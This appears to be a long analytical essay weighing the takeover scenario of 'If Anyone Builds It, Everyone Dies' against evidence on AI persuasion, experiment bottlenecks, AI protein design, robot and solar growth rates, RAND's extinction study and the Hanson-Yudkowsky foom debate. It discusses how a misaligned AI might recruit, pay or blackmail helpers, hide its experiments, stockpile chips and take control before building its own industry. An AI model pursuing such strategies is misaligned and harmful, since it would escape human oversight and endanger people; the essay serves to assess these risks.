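Researchers had paid these people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to ordinary life in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups and gave each person a chatbot to use for eight weeks. The first group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second group had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

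Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that experiments like Hackenburg's probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't make people argue with it. Karthik Tadepalli reaches a similar view from real-world evidence in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026). Every campaign and intelligence agency can now use AI that is more persuasive than experts, but he finds no evidence of an effect.

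This is good evidence against an AI persuading whole populations without their noticing. It is less informative about the plans in the book, where the AI needs a limited number of helpers and can pay or blackmail them. An average shift of 1 point could include a few people who changed their minds a great deal. Neither study tested whether an AI could get someone to rent a building and ask no questions, which is different from changing their view of an economic policy.

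## Would a superintelligence have to wait for experiments?

Yudkowsky and Soares guess that a superintelligence could crack the secrets of DNA in less than a week, which is the boldest claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about turning thought into technology. The week covers only learning to design genomes, and growing the organisms would take longer. In passages quoted in Lee's Understanding AI review, they say that the hard part of custom biology is understanding the "design language" of DNA rather than making the tools. They describe trees as "self-replicating factories that spin air into wood", and infer that a mind with a deep enough grasp of biochemistry could build self-replicating factories of its own.

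Lee thinks even a superintelligence would need slow experiments. But if an AI really could decipher DNA in a week, he might find it plausible that it would get far enough ahead in technology to outsmart everyone.

However fast the AI thought, that week would still contain only seven days of laboratory work.

### The shopping trip

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a civilisation that thinks a thousand times faster wouldn't necessarily invent things a thousand times faster. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they imagine someone who spends three hours buying groceries, two of them riding a horse to the shop and back. A car ten times as fast cuts the two hours to twelve minutes. The shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip takes an hour and twelve minutes, which is only two and a half times faster. Even an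 infinitely fast car couldn't make the trip more than three times faster.

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that extra processors can speed up a program only so far. If a fraction p of a job becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, p is 2/3 and s is 10, so S is 2.5. As s grows, p/s shrinks towards zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p), which is 3.

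The table applies the formula to a research project in which people divide their time between thinking and waiting for experiments.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 10 times faster | Speed-up if thinking is 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 909 |

If experiments take up half of research time, a mind that thinks ten thousand times faster than ours would do research barely faster than one that thinks a hundred times faster. Faster thinking alone could fit ten years of research into a week only if the experiments in those ten years took less than a week.

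However, the formula assumes the waiting time stays the same. A shopper who wrote a list on the way might need less than an hour in the shop. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a clever enough researcher could likewise find ways to wait less.

### Ways to wait less

How long a project has to wait for experiments depends mostly on how many must run one after another and how long each takes.

An AI can skip an experiment if existing data contain the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to AIs that learn to control robots, sometimes entirely in simulation. But a robot simulator works because engineers know the equations for how a metal arm moves, and nobody has equations that good for a living cell. DeepMind's protein-folding program learned from protein structures that experimenters had spent about fifty years measuring. For many questions about how a new organism would behave, nobody has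 yet taken the measurements.

A faster test also shortens the wait, but its results may apply to fewer cases. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks gave GPT-5 an automated laboratory and asked it to find cheaper ways to make proteins without using living cells. They used a jellyfish protein that glows green, because, according to Scientific American, it gives a quick and unambiguous signal. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports more than 36,000 experiments, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports that they cut the cost of making the protein by 40 per cent. But nobody knows whether the same recipes would suit other proteins. According to The Decoder, the team tried twelve others, and a common detection method could find only six of them.

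Running many tests at once shortens the total wait, though each test still takes as long. If a thousand cultures each need a day to grow, growing them one at a time takes nearly three years, and growing them together takes a day. Parallel runs can also make up for a test's unreliability. Suppose a quick test gives the right answer 70 per cent of the time. If an AI runs it 101 times and goes with the majority, it will be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, provided the errors are independent. If every run shares the same flaw, repeating the test won't correct it.

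Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest combining several tests in one complicated experiment. The results would be hard to untangle, but an AI that thought thousands of times faster than people would have time to do it. Combining tests or running them in parallel reduces the number of rounds, but neither helps when the AI can't choose its second experiment until it has seen the result of the first.

Building faster equipment shortens every later experiment but adds a wait at the start. A laboratory that takes six months to build and then works ten times as fast saves time only on work that would otherwise have taken about seven months or more. Yudkowsky and Soares's examples are a single bacterium that carries the genes for every drug an AI wants to make, and a bacterium that responds to instructions sent by radio. These might eventually save a great deal of time. But designing the radio-controlled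 bacterium would already require understanding much of how DNA works, so an AI couldn't use it to gain that understanding in its first week.

Their last suggestion is to take the ten best guesses about how the world works and build a device that works whichever is true. Engineers did something like this with GPS satellites, by allowing for the possibility that Einstein's theory was wrong about their clocks. That was one question with two possible answers, but ten such questions have 1,024 combinations of answers, and there may be no design that works for all of them. If the truth isn't among the guesses, the AI will find out when the finished device fails, so it has only postponed the test.

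People do test less when tests are expensive. Software engineers constantly try things out and fix whatever breaks, whereas the builders of a space probe spend a long time getting it exactly right before launch. They also give it equipment they can control from Earth, so they can try new experiments without launching another probe. But in the book itself, according to Kraus, Yudkowsky and Soares compare aligning a superintelligence to building a space probe because defects often appear only after launch. An AI would presumably make fewer mistakes than human engineers, but it would run the same kind of risk if it replaced testing with thought.

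### The genome and the eclipse

The first of Yudkowsky and Soares's two historical cases is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA. By their account, people expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. They say researchers mapped most of the genome in the final two years, using better methods and equipment.

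The project is a good example of people noticing a bottleneck and working on it, but it is weak evidence for a large speed-up. Finishing in thirteen years instead of fifteen is only about 15 per cent faster. The fast part also seems to have come a little earlier than Yudkowsky and Soares say, since researchers announced a draft of most of the genome in June 2000, almost three years before the project finished. They had spent most of the 1990s developing the maps, methods and machines that made the fast part possible. A superintelligence might have thought of the better methods in 1990, but somebody would still have had to build the machines.

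Reading a genome is also unusually easy to divide up. Laboratories in different countries could work on different stretches of DNA at the same time, because each chromosome can be read without the others. Finding out what the genes do is harder to divide, since what one gene does often depends on many others. Biologists have had nearly the whole human sequence since 2003 and are still working out what much of it does.

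The other case, Einstein's general theory of relativity, is better evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data. The test used photographs of stars near the Sun during the eclipse of 1919 to measure how far the Sun's gravity bent their light. Yudkowsky and Soares think the wait held up no real progress, because careful thinkers could already tell that Einstein was right. His theory accounted for a slow shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong. Scientists give less credit for explaining old data, since a theorist may have adjusted the theory to fit. Yudkowsky and Soares call this rule a crutch for a civilisation prone to hindsight bias and cheating, and think a good enough reasoner could do without it.

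Astronomers had known about Mercury's shift since 1859, more than half a century before anyone explained it. In this case, science had the evidence but lacked the thinking to make sense of it.

But Einstein also got the bending of starlight wrong at first. The eight years presumably start in 1911, when he published an early prediction that was half the correct size. A German expedition went to Crimea to check it at an eclipse in 1914, but the First World War stopped it. If the astronomers had succeeded, they would have shown that his prediction was wrong. Einstein doubled the figure in 1915, when he completed the theory, without any new measurement of starlight. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view of how much a great thinker can do without experiments. But it also means that Einstein had the wrong answer for four years, with no measurement to show him the error.

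Einstein's problem suited this way of working. Mercury's orbit depends on the Sun and a few planets, and astronomers could state the unexplained part as a single number. Any new theory of gravity also had to agree with Newton's wherever Newton's worked, which ruled out most of the alternatives. But a biologist who wants to know what a new gene will do in a cell faces thousands of interacting molecules, and many of the interactions haven't been measured. The existing biological data may contain an old anomaly, like the one in Mercury's orbit, that a better mind could explain at once, but there are probably also many questions the data can't answer.

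Yudkowsky and Soares add that a civilisation with space flight could have tested Einstein's theory in less than a day by putting clocks on satellites. That figure leaves out the time needed to develop space flight, and nobody launched a satellite until 1957. A superintelligence would surely have launched one sooner, but it would still have had to build a rocket before it could run the test.

### Protein designs that had to go to the laboratory

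AI systems are already reducing the number of experiments needed to find binders, which are proteins that stick to a chosen target, usually another protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target in this way. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) reports that early projects tested between 10,000 and 100,000 computer-designed proteins to find binders, while recent methods need to test only tens or hundreds.

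In his own study, Anthropic's Claude ran whole design projects, each lasting 24 or 48 hours. People gave it a list of targets, a computing budget and about 16,000 words of guidance. Claude researched the targets, chose where on each one the designs should bind, ran open-source protein-design programs and submitted 30 ranked designs per target. Two outside laboratories then made and tested them. Of the 1,320 designs, 354 (27 per cent) bound, as did 49 per cent of those Claude ranked first. On one target, which had recently been the subject of an open competition, 28 of Claude's 90 designs bound, compared with 9 of 245 in the competition.

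OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, describes a test of how much a general-purpose model can do by itself. GPT-6.2 used reasoning and ordinary code to design the shapes of small binders for five targets. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which designs to test. A partner company, Onava, tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9 per cent) bound. ifeng Tech's *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Independently Design Protein Structures* (2026) compares this with the 19 per cent in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, though the targets were different. GPT-6.2's success varied by target, and oaoage's *OpenAI Designs Proteins with GPT-6* (2026) lists 18 binders for one, 8, 5 and 3 for the next three, and 1 for the last.

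These results support Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that better thinking can replace a great many experiments, but a final round of testing is still needed. About half of Claude's first choices failed, and only laboratory tests could show which. One of its 16 targets clumped together during testing and gave no usable results, so Shanehsazzadeh left it out of the totals. For another target, called MBP, none of the 30 designs bound. If each design had an independent 27 per cent chance of binding, all 30 would fail less than once in 10,000 attempts, so they probably failed for some common reason that Claude hadn't foreseen. The same could happen to an AI that acts on its ten best guesses, because all ten may share a mistake.

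Binding is also only an early step. As oaoage points out, researchers must then test whether the protein binds only its target, stays stable, has the intended biological effect and is safe. Designing a genome would be much harder still, since even a simple bacterium needs hundreds of proteins that work together. An AI could save a lot of work by copying most of them from existing organisms, but this would limit how far its design could depart from those organisms.

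### Delays that would remain without laws

Drug development is slow, but some of its delays exist to protect patients, and a misaligned AI could ignore those. Insilico Medicine (2026), a company that uses AI to discover drugs, says it finds a candidate drug in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, and makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules for each project. By the company's figures, AI has made this stage about two and a half times faster.

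Its most advanced drug, rentosertib, treats a disease that gradually scars the lungs. AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, those who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air at the end than at the start, while the average in the placebo group fell by 20 millilitres. The Phase 3 trial, a larger test of whether the drug works and is safe, will follow 320 patients for 52 weeks each, and designing the molecule faster would not shorten that time.

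An AI that didn't care about safety or law could skip ethics committees, consent forms and regulatory review. It could start every patient on the same day and stop as soon as it had learned enough. But part of the year is needed because the disease progresses slowly. Patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis, so a week is too short to see whether a drug has slowed their decline. An AI could avoid this kind of delay only by choosing projects that produce results quickly.

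Even quick biological experiments take time. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 made a standard procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. OpenAI tested it on a method of joining pieces of DNA partly because each round of experiments takes only one or two days, which OpenAI considers relatively fast. Much of that time is spent waiting for bacteria to grow, and ignoring regulations would not make them grow faster. At that pace, a week allows three to seven rounds.

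So an AI starting with today's knowledge and laboratories could crack the secrets of DNA in a week only if it needed no more than about seven rounds of experiments like these, or quickly found much faster ones. Nobody can rule that out, since each round could include thousands of tests that a superintelligence had spent decades of its own time designing. But existing AIs still get about half of their best guesses on single proteins wrong, so Lee's doubts that a week would be enough seem justified.

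Secrecy would slow the AI down further. Running tests in parallel is one of the best ways to save time, but it takes so much equipment and material that it is hard to hide. Laboratory work today also takes people. In Shanehsazzadeh's study, a person set up the computing account and people placed the orders with the laboratories. According to The Decoder, Ginkgo's automated laboratory still needed staff to handle the chemicals and oversee changes to the procedure. An AI that was still hiding might have to settle for a few small experiments, while one that had already won could run as many as it had laboratories for.

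A superintelligence that had to wait for experiments might still defeat humanity. In the book's story, Sable relies on money, human helpers and sabotage before it causes a pandemic, and none of those three requires a breakthrough in biology. An AI could also try to improve itself while it waited, though AI research needs experiments too, which are limited by computing power.

The delay would help people only if they used it. Lee expects rival companies to match the first superhuman AI within a few months. If he is right, a weapon that took the AI a week to develop could give it a decisive lead. If the weapon took three years, the AI's rivals might have the same weapon or a defence against it by the time it was finished.

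## Could an AI keep itself running without people?

If everyone on Earth died, the data centres that run AI would soon lose power. Most power stations need people to operate them and deliver their fuel, and a data centre's back-up generators usually hold enough diesel for a day or two. So an AI that killed everybody while it still depended on them would also destroy itself.

An AI that wanted to keep pursuing its goals would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could replace them. That reason disappears once the replacement exists, and it won't restrain an AI that misjudges how much it needs people. An AI could also defeat humanity while still needing people, by taking power and keeping them working in the power stations for years.

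The AI wouldn't have to replace the whole human economy, most of which exists to feed, house, treat and entertain people. Suppose it needed only 10,000 chips, each drawing 1.5 kilowatts including cooling. About 40 hectares of ordinary solar panels in a sunny place could supply the required 15 megawatts, with batteries for the night. Such panels last around 25 years. With a warehouse of spare parts and enough capable robots to install them, the AI might keep running for a long time without making anything complicated.

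The AI couldn't do anything very ambitious that way, though, and the spares would eventually run out. Advanced chips are among the hardest things to make. Nearly all the machines that print them come from one Dutch company, ASML, and each machine contains more than 100,000 parts from suppliers around the world. To last indefinitely or to grow, the AI would need an industry that could reproduce all of its own equipment.

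### From borrowed factories to its own

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the AI would first use the computers, power supplies and machines that people have already built. It would then use existing robots to build better robot factories, and existing DNA laboratories to make its own biotechnology. Each generation of equipment would help build the next until the AI no longer needed people.

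The first step is easy, since AI companies already pay people to keep their models running. The middle step looks harder, because most factories today still need human workers, and the AI would need people's cooperation until its robots could take over. It might not have to work in secret, because companies want robot factories for their own reasons and would welcome an AI's help in designing them.

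Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that once a computer can do something, it can soon do it on a huge scale. That is true of anything an AI can do by copying itself onto more computers. But those computers have to be built, which the supplement says people or AIs can do "at the speed of industry". So how long an AI would need people depends largely on how fast industry can go.

### Algae, giraffes and diamond

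The fastest industry seriously proposed would use molecular machines. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with algae. An algal cell can be about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. It runs on sunlight and can copy itself in less than a day. It contains ribosomes, molecular machines that link small molecules called amino acids into chains, in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. The chains fold into proteins. Nearly identical ribosomes build porcupines, fruit flies and bacteria. Some of the proteins assemble other materials, which is how animals make bone and trees make wood.

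So microscopic solar-powered factories that copy themselves are possible. Yudkowsky and Soares think a good designer could greatly improve on them, because evolution is slow and can't plan. Even a mutation that raises reproductive success by 3 per cent takes an average of 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. Evolution also rarely produces improvements that need several changes at once. In giraffes, for example, a nerve between the brain and the throat runs down the neck, round an artery near the heart and back up, about fifteen feet in all. The nerve took a direct path to the gills in fish, and no single small change would give giraffes a shorter route.

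Protein is also a weak building material. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are at least ten times weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond. This weakness helps evolution, because small random changes to a loosely held protein often produce another that works, but an engineer would not need it. In 1998, Robert Freitas, the author of *Nanomedicine*, designed an artificial red blood cell with a shell of diamond or a similar crystal. By his calculations, it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. Nobody knows how to make one, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that his exact design may not work. They use it to show how far biology is from the limits of what is possible.

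In *Nanosystems* (1992), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed mechanosynthesis, in which tiny devices move reactive molecules to exact positions and bond them there. Ordinary chemistry mixes molecules and lets them collide, which Yudkowsky and Soares compare to shaking a bag of LEGO bricks. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes the desktop factory Drexler has in mind, which would take in common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon and build whatever a data file described, much as a 3D printer does.

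According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a superintelligence with Drexler's technology could make tiny factories that double in number every hour. If the first weighed a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and nothing ran short, the factories would together weigh more than a tonne after sixty hours. An AI with such factories might no longer need the human economy within weeks, and it wouldn't have to reproduce ASML's supply chain first.

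Algae also double quickly, but in practice they run short of something they need before they cover the planet. The LessWrong post *Grey goo is unlikely* points out that a lack of iron often limits the growth of algae and bacteria, and that a machine made largely of rare materials would have trouble copying itself outside controlled conditions. Yudkowsky and Soares's machines would avoid such shortages by building themselves from the elements in air, but they would then have to do without the metals that most of today's machines need.

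### What physics allows and what anyone can build

The best-known dispute about Drexler's idea was with Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001, Smalley raised two objections. He argued that to control a reaction, a machine would need fingers to hold every atom near the reaction site, and there wouldn't be room for them all because fingers are made of atoms too. He also argued that some atoms would stick to the fingers and couldn't be released. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Ribosomes already guide molecules into place without fingers, so the objections couldn't rule out molecular assembly in general.

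Smalley made his better argument in their 2003 exchange of letters. He said that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, and that nothing working like them in water could make steel or silicon crystals. If Drexler's machines were to work without water, Smalley said, Drexler had to explain what chemistry they would use. Drexler answered that they would work without water, using mechanical positioning, and pointed to his calculations in *Nanosystems*.

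The introduction to *Grey goo is unlikely* mentions the view that Smalley argued against an unworkable approach he had made up. This criticism seems fair for his argument about fingers but not for his argument about water. Ribosomes are proof that molecular factories can make proteins and, through them, materials such as bone and wood, but not that a dry factory can make diamond gears. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest getting there in stages, with ribosomes making proteins that build small, precise tools, which then build smaller and stronger ones. That may well be possible, but each stage would be a research project in itself.

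Even if physics allows such machines, nobody can calculate when they will exist. Drexler and his co-authors wrote in the Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress* that the behaviour of molecular machines is "a matter for calculation" but that timetables "can only be guessed at". In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council accepted that theorists could make such calculations, but concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency these systems would eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time" (quoted in Wikipedia's *K. Eric Drexler*). The grantmaker Open Philanthropy found little consensus on whether this kind of manufacturing is feasible, how to develop it or when it might arrive.

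In 1989, two physicists at IBM spelled out the company's initials by moving 35 xenon atoms one at a time. But a bacterium contains roughly a hundred billion atoms, and a machine that placed one every second would need more than 3,000 years to build something that size. A molecular factory therefore needs vast numbers of tools working at once. Only a molecular factory could make those tools cheaply, so the first one is much harder to build than the second.

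In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots*, the pseudonymous writer titotal (2023) reviewed how far research on diamond mechanosynthesis had got, why it was so difficult and how much machine learning might soon speed it up. He is a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, and he consulted Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham about the experiments. He is sceptical that even a highly capable AI could invent the technology quickly. He doesn't claim to be an expert on mechanosynthesis, and he told a critic that he was investigating one method Yudkowsky had proposed, not trying to debunk AI risk as a whole.

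Yudkowsky and Soares accept that early superhuman AIs might not be able to build everything physics allows. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could build Drexler's machines, because they think the problem mostly requires thought and the testing needn't take long. The slow steps in biology give some reason to doubt that testing would be quick. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, with smaller gains where experiments are slow or expensive. If human researchers would have needed fifty years to build a molecular factory, an AI working ten times as fast would still need five, and it would need another way to keep its computers running in the meantime.

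The book's argument doesn't depend on this technology. Yudkowsky and Soares left the analysis out of the book and say humanity would lose even if nothing like it were possible. Without the technology, the AI would have to replace human workers with robots.

### Robots that build robots

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill of the research group Forethought describe a possible "industrial explosion" in three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories copy themselves without human help, and finally molecular manufacturing takes over. An AI would stop needing people at the start of the second phase, which requires no molecular machines.

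There aren't nearly enough robots yet for an AI to keep itself running without people. In *How fast could robot production scale up?*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that factories made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that production was doubling every six months. If that pace continued, production would pass a billion a year in about eight years. But Epoch warns that the trend starts from a tiny and unusual base. Manufacturers made 570,000 robotic arms in the same year, and production of those was doubling only every eight years. People run the factories behind both trends. AI that could do the work of the engineers and managers might speed up production, a possibility Epoch leaves out.

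Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has estimated how fast an economy could grow if robots did all the work. He starts from the US government's input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from the others. He replaces human labour with robots and computers, assumes that the economy reinvests everything it makes, and calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together. His main result, given in Forethought's interview *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, is that output could double roughly every year. An economy growing at 3 per cent a year takes about 23 years to double.

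The yearly figure assumes manufacturing methods that companies use now or have used in the past. In *The AI industrial explosion, part 4*, Binder asks how much faster better technology could make it, beginning with energy, the industry that limits growth most. The important number is the energy payback time, meaning how long a power source takes to produce the energy that went into making it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. Because each new panel can immediately help to power the production of more,

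shortest doubling time = payback time × ln 2 ≈ payback time × 0.69

so these panels could double in number in about seven days.

Today's solar panels take around a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, largely because manufacturers build them to survive decades outdoors. An economy that doubles every few months would not need panels that last that long. Binder's panel is a thin plastic film designed to last one year. Robots would unroll it on the ground and fasten it with steel staples. Two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, would produce the electricity, and iron-air batteries would store it for the night. With power lines 1,000 kilometres long, the whole system would generate as much energy as was used to build it in about ten days.

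The table gives the shortest doubling times for that system. Binder states the times in the second row, and the times in the first follow from his growth rates. The delays in the first row are the time needed to process materials, and those in the second also include the time needed to build the factories.

| Energy counted | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|
| Making the panels, cables and batteries | 7 days | 9 days |
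| Making the factories and machines as well | 13 days | 16 days |

Factories make such a difference because most factories in a fast-growing economy are new and have had little time to make up for the energy used to build them. Binder also considered designs with shorter power lines or no batteries, and allowed up to twelve days for transport between consecutive stages of production. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

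These are limits on how fast solar power could grow, not forecasts. Binder assumes abundant robot labour, decades of engineering advances and panels that nobody yet makes at scale. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests, although he expects simpler ones to work nearly as well. At about 100 terawatts, a few doublings beyond the world's present power use, the system would exhaust known reserves of iodine and caesium, so the AI would have to extract iodine from seawater and find a design without caesium. None of these problems looks impossible to solve. Binder is more worried about vehicles, robots and chips, which have longer supply chains and might limit growth more than energy does. He finds them harder to estimate from basic physics.

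Anyone trying to stop the AI would have far less time if each doubling took sixteen days rather than a year. Growing from one gigawatt to 18 terawatts, roughly what the world uses now, takes about fourteen doublings, or fourteen years at the slower rate and about seven and a half months at the faster one. The person who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is.

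Binder's work also suggests that an economy of molecular machines would grow more slowly than the hourly doubling in the supplement implies. The fastest algae double every couple of hours, but they can't generate electricity or carry energy over long distances. A molecular economy that stored power overnight and sent it across a country would still need batteries and cables, and Binder thinks it would take weeks to double. If it did everything locally, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days. These estimates are compatible with the supplement's hourly doubling, since a speck that only has to copy itself can double much faster than an economy that has to supply power for other work. A reader of *The industrial explosion* objected to Forethought's use of biological growth rates as a guide to the limits, because evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible design, just as a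 cheetah's speed sets no limit for robots. The objection is fair, but it doesn't affect Binder's estimate for molecular machines, which he gets from the energy needed to make and connect the parts.

Another difficulty is that a robot economy making 99 per cent of its own parts would still depend on people for the rest. Chips would probably be the last thing it learned to make, but they are small and light, so an AI could stockpile many years' supply while people were still making them. It could then spend those years learning to do without human suppliers.

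Nobody seems to have worked out in detail how small a self-sufficient industry could be. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that people debate how capable AIs will become but rarely discuss how hard particular technologies are to build. Epoch wants researchers to choose a technology, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they think and what equipment they control, and then estimate how long development would take. Binder's work on solar power is the only public example of this that Epoch knows of.

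Such studies have worked before. In 1903, Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before any rocket got to space. Epoch admits that it chose examples that had succeeded. But the method doesn't require anyone to understand a superintelligence. If a billion AIs as good as human experts could build a self-sufficient industry in three years, a billion cleverer ones could too. If the human-level AIs couldn't, people would at least know which step a superintelligence would have to get around.

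### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

In a 2025 study, three researchers at RAND, a US think tank known for its work on nuclear strategy, assumed that an AI was trying to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, describes the study in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They then tried to disprove it by examining whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered disease or climate change.

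Vermeer's team concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive and could rebuild the population. They judged disease a plausible but difficult route to extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI that secretly organised the production of much more powerful greenhouse gases might.

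The team found that an AI would need four capabilities in every case. It would have to adopt human extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, and persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human support, because the first disaster would leave survivors and the AI would have to continue acting after society had begun to collapse. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about but not impossible, and that somebody might create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps by accident. He opposes halting AI development and recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases, better monitoring for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

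The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's finding that AI is *currently* unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own. Yudkowsky and Soares would agree, since their prediction is about AIs that don't exist yet. They would disagree that an AI has to make extinction its objective. In their account, people die as a side effect of what the AI does with the planet. The AI would have no reason to hunt for survivors, but they may have nothing left to live on.

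The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on such dangers, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that a superintelligence wouldn't be limited to three methods that people have already thought of, and that conquerors seldom begin by killing everybody. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. Once an AI was in control, it could take as long as it liked over whatever came next. A reader correctly answered that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction. Even so, RAND's fourth requirement is much easier to meet if the AI takes control first and builds its robots afterwards.

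Rotterdam is an imperfect precedent because the German army was already in the country and the Dutch could expect most of their people to survive an occupation. People who believed that an AI meant to replace them would have less reason to surrender, and the engineers building its robots would have a strong reason to sabotage the machines. The AI would therefore do better to let people think they were working for their own benefit.

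## Could one AI's lead grow into power over everyone else?

If an AI needed years to build its own industry, rivals would have time to emerge. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom considers whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to give it complete control of the world.

Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long it lasts and how fast its holder can turn it into power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. But it had only a few bombs at first, and it had neither the means nor the desire to conquer everyone else before its monopoly ended. An AI that could disable every competitor in three weeks would gain more from a lead of one month.

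Bostrom thinks an AI project's chance of getting far ahead of the others depends a lot on how long an AI takes to go from about human level to superintelligence. If it takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes decades, many projects will be making the transition at once. For anything in between, he thinks either outcome is possible.

### The company that kept its tools to itself

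Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued about this in a series of blog posts in late 2008. MIRI published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013. "Foom" is their word for an AI improving itself very quickly.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that makes tools for making tools and sells almost nothing. Its engineers use each improvement to make the next one. The company plans to keep doing this in private until its costs are low enough to enter most industries and dominate them. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working, and why anyone should find it more believable when a small team of AIs carries it out.

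The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up without ever becoming radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson thinks this happened because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

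Hanson also listed what makes the best competitor in a field pull far ahead. Leads grow when past wins make the next win easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They shrink when firms need inputs from each other, share standards and can find out what the others are doing. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the gains from farming and industry were spread much more evenly. Hanson thinks this is mainly because information leaked more easily, which he finds encouraging.

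Yudkowsky agreed with the list. His main addition was how quickly a competitor can use what it produces to improve itself further. He thinks this helps explain why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. He also pointed out that any number of people can use a good design, but an AI that took over the poorly defended computers on the internet could then keep other AIs off them.

Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that Hanson treated AIs as cheap humans. Hanson did expect rapid growth, and guessed that an economy run by machine minds might double every week to month. But Yudkowsky thought Hanson had assumed that these minds would behave like people, when the interesting question was what would happen if someone built a bigger or better brain. In his view, more minds of the same kind couldn't substitute for a better one, just as four chimpanzees don't add up to one human. Hanson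 answered that he had discussed faster minds too, and that any model has to leave out detail.

Hanson summarised Yudkowsky as claiming that one AI could go from weak and unnoticed to ruling the world within a few weeks, mostly by its own efforts. Yudkowsky replied that a week sounds short only to humans. An ordinary processor can carry out about 10^15 sequential operations in that time.

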